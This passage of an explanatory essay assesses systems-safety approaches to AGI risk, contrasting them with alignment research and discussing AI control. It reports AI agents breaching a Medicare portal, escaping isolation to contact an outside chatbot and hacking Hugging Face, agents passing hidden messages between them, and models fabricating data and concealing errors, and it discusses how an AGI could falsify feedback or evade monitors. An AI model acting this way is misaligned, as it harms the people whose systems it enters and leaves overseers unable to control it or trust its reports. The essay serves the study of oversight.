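The researchers analysed imagined systems that they had designed themselves, so some of their findings reflect their own design choices. For example, they made public relations one of MILTON's five main tasks, so the method was bound to identify risks to public relations. They also report that MILTON's social network is about twice as dense as those in an earlier study of darknet markets, but they drew MILTON's network themselves.

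The count of 363 risks depends on how finely the analysts divided the system. The task network has only 15 links, and the team defined its tasks broadly to keep the networks manageable. If they had split each task in two, they would probably have found many more risks, even though MILTON would be no more dangerous. The count also doesn't reflect how likely or severe each risk is. MILTON has 132 efficiency risks and 21 risks to human control, but losing control of the state's roads would do far more harm than slowing down a bus route.

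McLean and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated their models or the risks they identified. They explain that they had to use an envisioned world because AGI doesn't exist yet, that members of the team developed EAST and EAST-BL and have long experience in road safety, and that no outside experts are available because nobody seems to be building an AGI to manage roads. The first reason is fair, but the last overlooks the many people who understand parts of MILTON's world. Traffic engineers, police officers who write crash reports and insurers could have said whether the links looked realistic, and machine learning researchers could have commented on the controls. Carden's research on outdoor recreation had drawn on outsiders in this way.

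Knowing a method well doesn't make it accurate, either, and some of the best evidence for this comes from members of the same team. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, including Salmon, (2022) tested STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured whether an analyst who repeats an assessment gets the same answer, and how well the answers match a benchmark. All three methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity. STPA identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. They concluded that the methods are worth keeping if researchers improve them.

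In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack and Read compared four methods, including EAST-BL, on an invented workplace and found that STPA performed best overall. However, only one analyst used each method, so the differences may reflect the analysts rather than the methods. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of Net-HARMS, individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but their results became significantly more valid when the researchers pooled them. This suggests that several people should have broken MILTON's links separately and then combined their lists. In the actual study, one person did the work and others reviewed it, and reviewers can correct a list without noticing what is missing from it.

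Matching an expert benchmark shows only that analysts agree. A stronger test would be to list the risks of a real AI system before it enters service, then compare the list with the incidents of the next few years. That wouldn't prove that the methods work for AGI, but it would show whether they can predict anything about AI. For now, the MILTON and aircraft studies can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, and are most useful as sources of questions for designers, such as whether controllers will be able to see a system's plans before it acts on them.

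### Who else uses these methods for AI?

Other people have worked in the same safety tradition without starting from Carden's imagined systems. In 2024, risk modellers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's generic examples as a starting point for some of their work on loss of control. The preprint *The Moral Compass as a Design Constraint* adapts Rasmussen's framework to treat AGI alignment as a problem of control across several levels, and proposes displays that would show people the boundary of safe operation.

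The most developed example comes from Barrett and colleagues, who used STAMP and STPA in December 2025 to study how people lose control of AI systems. Researchers use "loss of control" for events as different as an AGI breaking out of a laboratory and a society slowly becoming dependent on AI. Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to define it as a system operating outside its safety constraints. This definition covers both sudden and gradual failures, as well as cases in which every AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Carden's argument depends on such cases being possible.

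They then examined each part of a simple control loop, including the controller's decision rules, its picture of the situation, the sensors, the means of carrying out commands, and the process under control. For each part, they wrote prompts about the features of AI that could make it fail. An AI can be the controller in such a loop or the thing people are trying to control. MILTON would be both, since it would control the traffic while its human team tried to control it.

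As a demonstration, they applied the prompts to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor online chats. Working through the steps of STPA, they traced unsafe actions to different parts of the loop. An analyst of such a system might ask what happens when suspects adopt slang that the agents misread. The agents would keep sending confident reports, and the officers reading them would have no sign that anything had changed.

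Barrett and colleagues provide a set of prompts and an example of how to use them, but they do not measure whether the prompts help analysts find more causes. Their scope is also narrower than Carden's. They concentrate on systems already in operation and leave aside alignment and whether anyone should build or deploy more capable systems. But an agency that already monitors chats with AI could try the prompts on its own system and compare the results with its incident records, which nobody can yet do with MILTON.

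## How does the approach differ from technical alignment research, and do the objections to it hold?

Technical research on AGI safety mostly studies the AI model itself and asks how developers can train, test and restrain it. Carden studies the model together with the people, organisations and rules around it. A paper from the AI company Google DeepMind shows where the two approaches meet. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the dangers of AGI into four areas:

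- misuse, in which a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend
- mistakes, in which the AI does harm without realising it, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance
- structural risks, in which several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

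Carden's approach differs in its focus on the last two, mistakes and structural risks. Routing commuters past a school was a mistake in this sense, because the navigation app had no information about the children. If three rival apps each kept sending traffic to whichever street the other two had left empty, the risk would be structural, because no company could solve the problem alone.

Shah and colleagues consider only harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole. They work on misuse and misalignment and leave out mistakes and structural risks. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. They call structural risks a much bigger category but say that addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They also describe technical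 work as half of the picture, with governance as the other half. So they don't dispute Carden's claim that alignment is insufficient, and much of what they leave to others is work he wants his discipline to help with.

DeepMind's researchers may be too confident that ordinary testing can handle mistakes. It failed at Moerdijk, where nobody repeated the safety tests after the catalyst changed. That accident came nowhere near harming humanity as a whole, and neither Carden nor DeepMind's researchers offer evidence on whether similar errors could do so once a single AI system runs thousands of plants.

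### Two ways to investigate one incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach illustrates how the two approaches differ, though Carden does not use it as an example.

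An alignment researcher would study why the agent went into the portal and whether it would do the same elsewhere. OpenAI's own staff would apply the remedy by changing the model's training or the software that restrains it. The evidence would come from the model's behavior in tests.

Researchers can run such tests on real models, which is a great advantage. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the test results, but separate audits showed no improvement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". So some training carries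 over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on it.

An analyst using Carden's approach would study the whole path from the AI agent to the Australian government, asking whether the people who ran the portal could see that an agent was inside it, who at OpenAI knew, and whose job it was to tell the government. The remedies might be better defences on the portal, a reporting law or a regulator with the power to investigate, so officials and the portal's staff would have to act as well as developers. The evidence would come from records, interviews and a map of who controls what. It would be weaker than evidence from a laboratory test, because nobody can rerun the incident with a different regulator and compare the results. But testing the model could not have revealed that ministers would wait three months to hear about the incident.

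The incident only partly supports Carden's argument. A better-aligned agent would not have broken in, and a legal duty on OpenAI could have led to earlier disclosure. Carden calls both remedies essential but insufficient, yet they might have been enough here. The only part of the problem they don't address is the portal's defences.

Reporting is still largely up to the companies. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the deadlines OpenAI set itself that September. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so the public could wait longest to hear about incidents like the Medicare breach, though OpenAI might warn the victim earlier. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the industry has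 no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

### AI companies now control more than the model

The two approaches were further apart in 2023 than they are now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines alignment with isolation, monitoring and blocking of dangerous requests. The company concedes it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

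One incident in the same report shows why such arrangements matter. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. An analyst using STPA would call this a stop command given too late. A faster decision would have saved far more time than a better monitor. OpenAI now has a central "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person still has to give that order.

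OpenAI has also borrowed a practice from older safety-critical industries. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before they continue a major training run. The company treats this as a goal, and doubts that such arguments can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". Carden gave much the same reason for reassessing an AI system whenever it gains a function. OpenAI had met this problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests before restoring access for some people.

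Most of these controls belong to the company that builds the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covered models and the software around them in its report on common safety measures, but not risk governance or safety culture. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues, as Carden does, that people need to assess risk at the sociotechnical level, and adds that the necessary expertise often lies outside AI companies. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself now asks governments to place security duties on users and on the companies that host and deploy AI, as well as on those that develop it.

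Carden wrote in 2023 that efforts to control AI risk remained mainly within computer science, led by developers who stood to profit. The point about computer science is now dated, but his concern about profit still applies, because a company that profits from AI is designing many of the new controls, deciding which of its own failures to publish and proposing laws for everyone else.

### What his co-authors doubted

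No published work appears to criticize Carden by name. The closest thing is his co-authors' answers to the same questions in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They were not replying to him, but several of their views conflict with his.

Cooke, who studies teams of humans and machines, rejected the premise that AGI is possible. She argued that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that developers should build narrow tools for dull, dirty or dangerous work instead of copying human abilities. But AGI only has to match what people can do, so it could work differently from human intelligence. Progress since then has also badly weakened her claim that AGI is impossible. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and its staff use its models for everyday work.

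Progress can't settle the separate question of whether anyone should want AGI. Carden's only answer is that powerful people are determined to build it, which is a reason to prepare for AGI but not to welcome it.

Cooke also thought that the risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or ill. But unlike a gun, an AI system may attack a target that no person chose. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says nobody had instructed them to target it.

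Cummings, a professor of robotics, worried more about people who trusted existing AI too much. She cited Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat while the car drove itself, and she called ChatGPT a brittle, "unquestionably narrow" tool. Few people would call today's models narrow, but her warning has become more serious, because someone who has seen a hundred good answers in a row is less likely to catch an invented one than someone whose chatbot makes mistakes every day. Fried and Sabin report that one OpenAI model made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures, and that others tried to conceal their mistakes.

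She objects mainly to Carden's choice of subject, and his method can accommodate that objection. He wants analysts to start with current systems, and the hospital where doctors stopped reading referral letters is a case of overtrust. But he doesn't say how a regulator with a small budget should choose between studying hospitals today and imagining AGI in 2050.

Carden calls alignment essential, but Baber, who works on human-computer interaction, argued that it cannot solve the risks of AGI at all. In his view, alignment assumes that researchers can turn human values into clear, consistent quantities for a machine to maximise. He wanted AI to learn instead from the consequences of actions in context, through narrative and negotiation.

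This is a good objection to writing down a formula for human values, but alignment researchers have other methods. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents explaining how it should act and why, which is closer to what Baber wanted. Lindsey's warning is a reason to doubt that these methods are reliable, but not a reason to think the goal is incoherent. Baber's position also fits Carden's methods better than it first appears, since he recommended using the values level of a WDA map to record what matters in a particular setting. A hospital and an army could then give AI different priorities without agreeing on a theory of human values.

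Hancock had written with Carden in 2019 and 2021 in favour of new controls, but by 2023 he doubted that HFE would have much effect. He argued that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps profits and drop it when it might reduce them. Professional standards come too slowly to make up for this. Automation partly resolves McLean's complaint about slow methods, but not Hancock's complaint about power, because faster analysis won't make a company act on the results.

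Recent events give both men some support. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, so a leading company will sometimes accept a costly delay. But it did so after an agent had reached the internet. Carden's best reply is that HFE doesn't need influence over companies if regulators use its methods and have the power to enforce the results. But parliaments would have to grant that power, and AI companies have influence there too.

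### A similar argument on LessWrong

A pseudonymous post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk, also argues that alignment and governance are necessary but insufficient, even together. Its author bases the argument on affordances, the actions an object makes possible, and constraints, which limit those actions. An office chair affords sitting, but someone could also drop it off a roof. Bolting the chair to the floor would prevent that, and so would the belief that hurting people is wrong. The author points out that many of society's controls rely on people's fear of jail or disapproval, and concludes that AI needs a new layer of controls throughout society. These could include limits on the sensors that give an AI information and on the equipment it uses to act.

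One reader complained that the post amounted to saying that someone will have to do something. The author accepted the criticism and promised examples of controls. The complaint also applies to Carden's 2023 answers, which name methods but no controls. It applies less to the MILTON study, which proposed controls, though mostly for the AGI and the people running it.

The same reader objected that the post has the form of a proof, with definitions and axioms, but that its conclusion doesn't follow. The objection is sound, because AI may differ from people in ways that defeat some controls and leave others intact. For example, an AI that doesn't fear prison still couldn't move a chair that is bolted down. Carden doesn't present his published work as a proof, and in 2019 he and his co-authors said only that many existing controls depend on human qualities. But the published work contains even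 less argument than the post for his central claim that alignment and legal limits are insufficient.

Another reader said that the post left out whole areas of technical work, such as making AI follow its operators' instructions and keeping control of an AI that turns out to be misaligned. Carden's summary of the field in 2023 leaves them out too. Shah and colleagues treat monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defence for when alignment fails, and these measures don't clearly fit either of Carden's two categories.

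That reader also warned that AI agents could form systems with no people in them. Carden and his colleagues have modelled AGI as one powerful member of a human system. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the July break-in, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages on a server where OpenAI stored software components. A network map of the kind used for MILTON could include such a link, but only if the analysts knew it existed.

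### Could an AGI outwit the controls?

Read, who worked with Carden on both AGI studies, expected that people probably could not monitor or control a superintelligent AGI through interfaces they designed, and that the AGI would probably design the interfaces itself. Hancock thought an AGI would try to break any limits people placed on it and would most likely succeed, perhaps too fast for anyone to react. Their predictions raise the hardest objection to Carden's approach, which is that controls are useless against a misaligned AGI clever enough to get past them.

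The methods in Carden's field are vulnerable to a deceptive AGI because they come from industries such as chemical processing, where a hazard may mislead operators but does not plan to. The controls that STPA produces depend on accurate feedback, which an AGI could deliberately falsify. Extra barriers may also help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Suppose a company has three barriers that each stop nine escape attempts out of ten. If they fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if one password opens all three, an AGI that steals it can get past them all.

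One response is to use AI to monitor AI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automated monitors that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run. Such monitors may read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect the model's motives. Shah and colleagues also plan to use AI for oversight, because they expect supervision to become harder as AI increasingly outperforms its supervisors. People would then need to know that the supervising AI is trustworthy, which is another alignment problem.

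The July break-in shows that a model can escape without being superhuman at everything, but it does not show that controls are hopeless, because OpenAI had reduced some safeguards for the test. Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents. In September the isolation failed again, but monitoring worked and people stopped the agent. Layers of control therefore help somewhat against today's models, but nobody knows how much they would help against an AGI that understood all of them.

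The best reply from the systems view concerns the period before such an AGI exists, when executives, engineers and officials decide whether to train it, what to connect it to and who can shut it down. The law can still influence those people. An AGI also can't open a valve or move money without access to equipment and accounts, so it matters which ones it can reach. But companies build AI to be useful, and more access makes it more useful, so the pressures that Rasmussen described would push them to connect it to more systems. An AGI could also persuade someone to give it access.

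Once a misaligned AGI is far more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a map of the surrounding organisations can't show that any control will hold. Safety would then depend on the AGI's goals. Carden allows for this by treating alignment as essential, but wider controls would still add least in the most dangerous case. The DeepMind paper doesn't solve that case either. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work, and they assume, much as Carden does, that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps.

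Developers could also stay away from that point until people are ready for it. OpenAI has called for limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not settle where the first threshold lies or how a company would pass the check. It would also require rival companies to keep to the same limits, a problem of incentives and enforcement that a safety regulator would recognise.
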